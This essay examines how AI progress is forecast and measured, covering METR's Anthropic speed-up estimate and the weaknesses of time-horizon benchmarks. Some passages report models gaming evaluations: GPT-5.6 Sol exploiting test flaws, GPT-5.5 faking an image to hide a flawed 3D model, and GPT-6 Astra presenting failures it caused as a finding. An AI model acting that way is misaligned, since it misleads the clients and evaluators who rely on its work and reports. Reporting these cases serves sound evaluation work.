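Evolution found that algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations' worth of search. AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and Erdil expects that total to grow 1,000-fold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the fifteen powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the extra compute covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the method, then adds that the real chance should be significantly higher than 10%, because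 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

AI Futures Project answers that AI test results are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain for how much compute human-level AI needs. It grants that some early forecasts based on the brain look good, but they also varied widely. Hans Moravec's estimate for AGI moved from 2010 to 2040, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both said the late 2020s, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. The group thinks extending measured trends has a better record than intuition alone, though it accepts that benchmark trends sometimes break.

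Erdil agrees that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at a basic level. Most of his examples also involve people guessing which kinds of task AI would learn, rather than extending a measured score. A hospital that wants better software for reading scans should therefore use a trend. If it wants a robot that can wash and dress patients, and today's robots almost always fail at this, there is no useful trend to extend. Reasoning from difficulty at least suggests that such a robot will come later than AI scientists, because evolution gave people very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for science. This reasoning is much less useful for predicting when the robot will arrive. Erdil's 20% depends on treating every power of ten as equally likely, and his only justification for that is that the true figure is unknown.

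### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR tried to measure it from inside Anthropic. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks on the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's list of what they had access to, quoted by thezvi, included scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, code counts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

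METR calculated the 1.9-fold speed-up mentioned earlier (interval 1.5 to 2.8) by plotting Anthropic's scores on its capability index against time and dividing the slope after October 2025 by the slope before it. The data included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reports. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

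METR then looked for the cause, and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez, discussing the findings on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. AI fitted the timing better, since the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On that estimate, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

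METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. In that model, AI would have to do about 97% of research tasks to speed up progress by as much as METR attributes to it, using the middle of the parameter ranges, or nearly 90% using the most favourable values. By Anthropic's count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish in August, under human supervision. Either AI assistance helps research much more than Kwa's cautious model allows, or AI caused less of the speed-up than METR believes.

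Readers can't tell which, because Anthropic's redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders relying on the judgement of METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

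The public evidence about staff productivity is weak. In informal Slack polls, employees with the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

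Code counts are less subjective but also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. He noted that others at METR disagreed. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would not double progress, for the reasons his model shows.

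The philosopher Toby Ord questions the size of the speed-up. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and Ord finds that allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. That may be true, but it gives outsiders no further evidence against Ord's figure. METR did repeat its analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and almost every version gave a speed-up of around two.

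Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, since its speed-up looks smaller against their models than against its own past. In that case, one company's growth can mislead forecasters about the whole industry. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's growth was speeding up.

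METR's finding applies only to tasks that are easy to grade. It is unknown whether Anthropic's models have improved twice as fast on messier work, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's and Google's.

Time horizons provide a partial check, and they don't show that the pace of progress has doubled. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4.9 hours, and a year later the leading models had reached about 40 hours. That is about one doubling every four months, almost exactly the trend since 2023. The comparison spans two task suites and leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models, so it doesn't refute METR's finding, but it is a reason not to divide the 490-day projection by 1.9. Dividing would also count part of any speed-up twice, because some of the models behind that projection came out after October 2025. A forecaster would do better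 to keep the central date and give more weight to earlier dates.

### Google DeepMind's account of its own pace

Google DeepMind looked for a similar speed-up in October 2026 and reported no significant one. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The company's internal index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 after. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes. Staff delegated 11.9% of changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. Google DeepMind also surveyed 12 senior staff and rated the risk from AI-accelerated research as low for now.

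The index rose about 30% faster after April, which matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, but about six months of results may not be enough to detect a change of that size. The comparison would also understate the change if AI had already begun to speed up Google's research in late 2025, as METR thinks it did at Anthropic, because the period before April would then include some of the faster progress.

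Google DeepMind's new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit, telling the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up model development and improved performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Google had released three other Gemini 4 models by then, so he may have had newer results in mind. But he was promoting a company that had just regained ground on its rivals, and a general remark is weaker evidence than an index of 92 tests. If that index keeps rising at 0.118 points a month for another year, Google DeepMind should have enough data to tell whether the faster pace is real.

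## How projections go wrong and how to notice

Wrong data can make a projected date wrong even if the forecaster fits a sensible curve and allows for changes in what drives progress. The best-documented cases involve METR's time horizons, because METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, and other people have rechecked its work. Small errors in a horizon have little effect on the projected date. At a doubling time of 129 days, a horizon that is 20% too long brings the date forward by about a month, while one that is ten times too long brings it forward by 14 months.

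### The test runs out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails. Once a model can solve the longest tasks, METR has no results that set an upper limit on the estimate. Its confidence intervals then become very wide, as Lee explains, whereas on an ordinary benchmark the best models bunch together near the top score.

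This happened with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026. METR put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Five tasks are very little evidence. If a model solves three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be from about 15% to 95%. Repeating the tasks doesn't help much. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that when an AI attempts one of METR's tasks several times, it succeeds every time or fails every time in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Six attempts at each of five tasks are therefore closer to five pieces of evidence than to thirty.

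METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The difference between 8 and 20 hours equals about 170 days of progress.

A shortage of tasks can distort the result in the middle of the range too. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. But its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the whole curve down. The post objects that people were drawing conclusions about AGI and the race between America and China from just 14 tasks.

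Readers can spot the problem by comparing the upper end of the interval with the length of the longest task. METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, but the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview extended to 61 and 55 hours, so the part of each interval above 30 hours was an extrapolation.

Adding longer tasks helps only temporarily. Metavert reports that in January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May the best model had reached the suite's limit again. Lee points out that timing people on tasks that last weeks is hard because many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do them. Kinniment and colleagues relied mainly on estimated times for the November suite.

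An easier remedy is to use the 80% horizon. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a suite whose tasks are too short to measure a model's 50% horizon can still measure its 80% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, well within the suite's range, and at the usual pace it would take another ten months to reach 16 hours.

This doesn't work for much higher success rates. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. If even 2% of those tasks were impossible, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

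### Agents cheat on the test

METR scores its tasks with software, so an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method the task forbids, instead of doing the work.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had in any other public model run with the same agent software. The evaluation's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating.

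| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Going from 11.3 hours to 270 would normally take about 19 months. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. It probably also makes the model look better than it is, because an agent has most reason to cheat on tasks it can't do honestly. METR's usual rule is the right one for a firm deciding whether to use the model, since work that only appears to meet the requirements is no use, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it tried to solve every task properly.

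METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable way to assess the model's risks, but a forecaster can't use Sol as evidence that the trend continued, because METR partly assumed that it would.

METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends on how the instructions are worded. Metavert describes cases in which agents lost marks for aiming for the score their instructions told them to aim for. Test designers therefore have some control over how much cheating they find.

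Anyone using such a test should ask how many successes the reviewers rejected, and what the score would be under the strictest and the most lenient rules. Cheating hardly matters if the two scores are close, but if they are as far apart as Sol's, the forecaster should leave the model out of the trend. METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, so a developer that reports no rejections on long tasks may not have checked for cheating.

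### Mistakes and choices in the analysis

Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep curves, so the curves it fitted sloped too gently. For a model that solves most of the tasks, a gentler curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

The mistake was equivalent to about 35 days of progress, which is small compared with the measurement's uncertainty. But it affected recent models more than early ones, so it also made progress look slightly faster than it was. METR (2026) reported later that month that the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

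The same note describes choices that matter more than the mistake did. METR's curve assumes that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a minute or two. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently everywhere. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

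METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it gave every model's curve the same slope. Fithian and Nguyen tested their own methods against that one and found that estimates for some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

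These choices have much less effect on the overall trend. In a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee, speaking personally, wrote that horizons still grow exponentially under many different curves. A projection that starts from the newest model depends more on the choice of curve, because that model is usually closest to the edge of the suite, where the choice matters most.

A published score that changes without new tests is a sign that the result depends on how the data are analysed. Forecasters can check this by fitting two or three other curves to the data and seeing how far the projected date moves. In METR's check, most reasonable choices of analysis gave a horizon within the published interval, so a forecaster who projected from both ends of that interval would already have allowed for those choices.

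### Weak human timings

A time horizon is only as reliable as the data on how long people take to complete the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR's data are very poor. In its original study, METR timed 97 tasks from HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, using 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It recruited the people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin says nobody can generalise from so few people to all software engineers.

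He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work. The bonuses he describes weaken this argument. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time people took, and the fastest person received a bonus of the full rate times that average. At $80 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, an extra hour was worth $80, but being the fastest was worth $320. The pay therefore rewarded slowness only for people who had little hope of being the fastest.

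METR also thinks experts would take less time than it measured, but its reason is that the people it timed were new to the work. It says most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which is some evidence of skill but doesn't make them representative.

METR has since measured how noisy the times are and found that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length. On METR's assumptions, the average of three attempts would usually be within a factor of 1.8. When METR had to estimate a time, 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four. Fithian and Nguyen report that 29% of the tasks in the January suite relied on such estimates.

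Much of this noise averages out over many tasks, but some of it doesn't, because the longest times in any noisy set are more likely to be too high than too low. If METR lists a task at 20 hours because the only person who finished it was unusually slow, a model that solves it gets credit for a 20-hour task even though it should take ten. Using one method, METR estimates that correcting for this would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

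Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler found that including them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If both corrections are about right, they roughly cancel. Neither is precise enough for a forecaster to assume they do, but together they suggest that METR's horizons are less inflated than Witkin's argument implies.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make a more basic objection, which better timing would not answer. They argue that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is. People take longer to count the words in a long passage than in a short one, but the long passage isn't a harder kind of problem. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years. Marcus and Davis think one could assemble a set of word-counting and question-answering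 tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another set that take 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 might solve half of each. They therefore call GPT-4's measured horizon of four minutes arbitrary.

METR partly answers this objection by counting only tasks that people can't easily split into separate pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and counting the words in a long text is similar. The stronger answer is that the time a task takes people predicts which of METR's software tasks AI will fail, as Fithian and Nguyen confirm, except for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. That range includes GPT-4's four minutes, so Marcus and Davis are largely right about their example, though their objection fails for METR's suite as a whole.

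In some fields, the time a task takes people may not predict well whether AI can do it. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and Fithian and Nguyen cite another study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Before using a time horizon for a new kind of work, a forecaster should plot AI success against human time. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, the horizon doesn't mean much. The forecaster should also check how many people attempted each task and how many of the times are estimates, especially for the longest tasks.

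### Training for the test

A model's score can rise faster than its general ability for two reasons. Test questions or their answers may have leaked into its training data, so it remembers them. Or its developer may have trained it on many similar tasks, which gives it a real skill but a narrower one than the score suggests. Developers have good reason to seek higher scores. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to beat each other's time horizons, and investors closely study the chart of those horizons.

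Witkin suspects that leaks have inflated METR's results. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original suite. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks.

In its March note, METR tested whether leaked answers had helped models. It left out every task it had listed publicly with a solution, about 15% of the newer suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, and some rose. If leaked answers had helped much, nearly all the horizons should have fallen.

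The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, equivalent to losing about 95 days of progress. The main reason was its results on five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. It succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found the high scores legitimate and thinks Opus 4.6 is good at tasks that involve making something run better or faster. This is plausible, since it also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. Even if METR is right, a forecaster who starts from 12 hours is relying heavily on a few tasks of one kind.

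A forecaster can't tell from private tasks whether a developer trained a model on similar ones. Marcus and Davis think developers have probably produced a lot of training data aimed at software tests, which would make progress on software a poor guide to progress on other work. A forecaster can check for this by comparing a model's gain on a famous test with its gain on a new or obscure test of the same skill. If the score on the famous test has risen much faster, the other test is the better basis for a projection.

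### Unequal conditions

Whether AI agents or people score higher on a task can depend on how long they have to work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on RE-Bench, which gives agents and human experts the same problems, agents scored four times as high as people when both had two hours, but people scored twice as high as agents when both had 32 hours in total. A chart based on either time budget alone would mislead readers about which was ahead.

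Differences in budget can also distort the trend from one model to the next. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks using $1 of computing power on each, and its successor solves 60% using $100. A straight line through those scores reaches 80% with the next model. But if the extra spending caused the gain, reaching 80% might cost $10,000 a task, possibly more than a person would charge. METR's expenditure horizon avoids this problem by counting all the costs for both the AI and the person.

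Tools have a similar effect. METR picks the agent software that suits each model and checks that the model had a large enough budget. This gives every model a fair chance, but a new model may have better tools than an old one. Marcus thinks much of the progress in early 2026 came from such tools, including ones that run and check code, rather than from larger models. A firm that buys the whole system benefits whatever the cause, but a forecaster who expects larger models to continue the trend needs to know how much of the trend came from tools. The forecaster could find out by running an old model with the new tools and budget.

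Some models are missing from the charts. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not measured. If the missing models are better than the ones on the chart, progress will look slower than it is.

Unreleased models are a bigger gap. According to Metavert, METR estimated that in February and March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR thought companies' internal models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours. At the usual pace of progress, public models were nearly two months behind internal ones at 50% success and four to six months behind at 80%.

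The delay between finishing a model and releasing it changes the slope of a public trend only if the delay itself changes. Suppose horizons double every four months inside a company, and its release delay grows from two months to six over one year. The public would see only eight months of progress that year, so the doubling time would appear to be six months. If the company then released everything at once, the public would see a sudden leap. Forecasters should therefore date models by when training finished, where developers disclose it.

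### A jump mistaken for a new slope

When a model scores far above the trend, that one result isn't enough to show whether progress is speeding up or has jumped once and will continue at the old rate.

People disagreed about this when Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Anthropic estimated how much faster its own capability index was rising by fitting one line before a chosen model and another after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the estimate was 1.9 times as fast as before. With the break at Opus 4.6, released about two months before Mythos Preview, it was 4.3 times. Moving the break by one model more than doubled the estimate because the second line then depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

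Marcus thought the excitement was misplaced. He noted that METR's chart covered only software and required only 50% success, and that a graph by Naam put Mythos Preview close to the trend on Epoch AI's broader index. But his point about 50% success doesn't help his case, because the jump looked larger at the stricter 80% standard. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 17.4 hours was roughly what the trend predicted two months after Opus 4.6, while its 80% horizon was about twice the previous best, though the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

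Later results provide a rough check. If a forecaster in April had started from 17.4 hours and shortened METR's doubling time by each of Anthropic's two factors, the smaller factor would have given a horizon of about 170 hours by METR's November update, and the larger about 3,200 hours, more than a working year and a half. Leaving the doubling time unchanged would have given about 59 hours. METR's actual result was about 40. The change of suite and the unreliable starting point might explain much of the gap between 170 and 40, but not the gap between 3,200 and 40.

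That doesn't prove Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. As thezvi argues, Anthropic's later, unreleased models are evidence of a lasting speed-up.

Forecasters can also be too slow to accept that the growth rate has changed. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported the faster rate when METR first suggested that growth had sped up in 2024. Later models confirmed it, and forecasts based on the slower rate were much too low.

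A simple way to test an apparent speedup is to remove the newest model and fit the trend again. If the faster slope disappears, the forecaster should use the old slope for the central date and the faster one for the early end of the range. The forecaster should give the faster slope more weight once two or three more models, preferably from different companies, fit it.

### Questions to ask about any chart of AI progress

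- Is the top score, or the upper end of its interval, beyond the hardest task in the test? If so, treat it as a rough minimum.
- How many different tasks decide where the newest point goes? Repeated attempts at the same task add little.
- How many successes did reviewers reject for cheating, and how much would the score change if they had counted?
- Does the projected date stay about the same with a different curve, and without the newest model?
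- Who were the people in the comparison, and how many of their results did someone estimate?
- Do the models do as well on private or newly written tasks?
- Did every model have a similar budget and similar tools, and which models are missing?

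## From a projected score to useful work

A firm can't decide when to use AI for a particular job from a projection of AI's time horizon alone, even if the projection is sound. The decision also depends on the success rate the job requires and on how closely the job resembles the tasks in the test.

### Turning a horizon into a date

A software firm whose programming jobs take a person 40 hours could estimate a date in four steps:

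1. Describe the job, including how long it would take a skilled person who is new to the project, since METR times its tasks that way.
2. Estimate the cost of running the AI and checking its work, and the damage from errors the checker misses.
3. Use these costs to work out the success rate the job requires.
4. Take a model's time horizon at that success rate and count the doublings it needs to reach the length of the job.

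Suppose a task would take a programmer 40 hours, checking the AI's work takes eight, and running the AI costs as much as two hours of the programmer's time. The break-even success rate is then 25% (10/40). If the checker missed costly errors, the firm might need a rate of 50%, and with no checking it might need 80% or 90%.

The table gives a date for each of these rates. It starts from the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and uses METR's doubling time of 129 days. METR published the 50% and 80% horizons, and the other two come from the curve that passes through them.

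| Success rate required | Mythos Preview's horizon | Wait until it reaches 40 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68 hours | None | April 2026 or earlier |
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 155 days | September 2026 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 476 days | July 2027 |
| 90% | 1.1 hours | 664 days | January 2028 |

Reaching 40 hours takes 1.2 doublings from 17.4 hours and 3.7 doublings from 3.1 hours. Requiring 80% instead of 50% therefore delays the date by more than ten months, with the same model and trend.

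The table assumes that horizons at every success rate double equally fast. METR expects roughly this, because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If horizons at high success rates are growing more slowly on real work, as OpenAI's records suggest, the last two dates are too early. The starting values are also uncertain, and METR's interval for the 80% horizon puts the 80% date anywhere from March to November 2027. The 25% row is the least reliable, because 68 hours is more than twice the length of the longest tasks METR used. The firm can check that row by trying the model on a few of its own jobs.

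METR's November results put the leading models at about 40 hours on its new suite, so the 50% date was at most two or three months early.

The first step can matter as much as the third. If the firm's programmers need 40 hours because they already know the code, a newcomer might need 120. The job is then three times as long on METR's scale, which delays every date by about 204 days. Naam mentions estimates that experts can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A tenfold difference would add 14 months.

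His figures for real work imply an even longer delay. The 80% line in the table reaches about nine hours by late October 2026, compared with his 16 minutes for OpenAI's own tasks. That gap is about five doublings, or 650 days. A firm whose work resembled OpenAI's would wait until about May 2029 for 80% success on 40-hour jobs, and longer if the gap is growing, as Naam believes. This delay already includes any difference between experts and newcomers, so adding a separate delay for it would count that difference twice. A horizon measured on the firm's own past jobs would be a better starting point.

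### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured useful work more directly, by giving AI agents projects that clients had paid people to do. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. They include architectural plans, product designs, videos, data analysis and web apps. People compare each AI result with the paid professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

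In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Some failures were basic, with agents handing in corrupt or empty files and ignoring parts of the instructions, according to Tech Brew (2025). Eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but even if it had failed all the others, its rate would still have been 14.6%. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

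A forecaster can avoid projecting past 100% by using the odds, the number of successes per failure. The odds were about 0.026 in October 2025, 0.19 in June 2026 and 0.70 in November. They grew by nearly 30% a month in both periods. At that pace they would reach 4, which is an 80% automation rate, in about June 2027. That date is only a rough guide, because it is based on three data points and the remaining projects may be unusually hard.

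These rates are already high enough for some clients. If running the AI and checking its work cost $90 on a $600 project, the break-even rate is 15%. An agent at 2.5% would lose the client money, and one at 16.1% would roughly break even. At 41.3%, the client would save about $158 per project, even after paying a professional to redo the failures. But these are average rates, and rates differ between fields, so a client who needs a 3D model can't assume that the rate for data analysis applies.

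Checking the work can also be hard. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. A client would have to open the 3D model in professional software to discover the flaws. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges, the judges ranked the AI models correctly but scored them far too generously, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times its true rate. A client who relies on an AI judge could therefore think that a system has passed break-even when it is well short.

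### One employer's standards

Work inside a firm is usually less fully specified than a freelance project. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on such work at their own employer, Epoch AI. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, they gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They graded the results by the same criteria they would use for an employee's work.

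The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart.

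In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. No model met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

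An AI that scores 82% for meeting individual requirements may fully complete far fewer than 82% of jobs. If a job has ten requirements and the AI meets each one 82% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports results from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for individual requirements but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Firms should therefore not use a partial-credit score as the success rate in the break-even rule.

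Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. A reviewer will catch an empty spreadsheet at once, but may have to read the sources to notice that a cost estimate ignores a change someone agreed to in a meeting.

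Epoch AI's result is partly due to its choice of tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks once AI can do them, they will keep finding that AI can't do the rest. The trial is good evidence that these models couldn't replace Epoch AI's staff on the tasks that remained, but it doesn't measure how much time the models could save the staff.

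The success rate also depends on how good the work has to be. In an MIT study covered by Fortune (2026), models from late 2025 produced work that was usable without edits on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing "superior" work never exceeded 50%. Many jobs with several steps need only a usable result, so Fortune goes too far when it concludes that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that require several steps, creativity or precision. A firm needs to set its quality standard before it can tell which success rate applies.

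### Whether the missing ingredient is reliability

AI's test scores have risen much faster than its contribution to most firms' work, and people disagree about why. Marcus thinks the main obstacle is reliability. On this view, models already have most of the necessary skills but fail too often and too unpredictably for firms to depend on them.

Kelly and colleagues, a team of Google researchers, tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on slightly different versions of each question, the five averaged 86%, so their failure rate rose from about one question in 33 to one in seven. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide a model's worst performance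 by measuring its best.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. The exam results are therefore more worrying for a firm that wants AI to read floor plans than for one that wants it to answer emails.

Consistency is also a problem on professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to calculate how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport, using expenditure reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt could have been as high as 91% if it was equally likely to get every question right, or as low as 62.5% if it never got the other questions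 right.

However, randomness can't explain all the failures. On most of METR's software tasks, an agent either succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt, so many of its failures would remain even if it always performed at its best.

### Whether the missing ingredient is judgement

Another explanation is that tests leave out the parts of work that AI does worst. Most benchmarks use well-defined tasks, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to Second Thoughts. Code that passes every test can also be too untidy for a colleague to use. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of having software score it.

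This weakness plausibly comes from how models are trained. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but developers can't easily reward a good choice of research topic, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks bear directly on whether AI can take over AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

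The ratings have still improved. METR described designs from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A forecaster can conclude from this that judgement is improving, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

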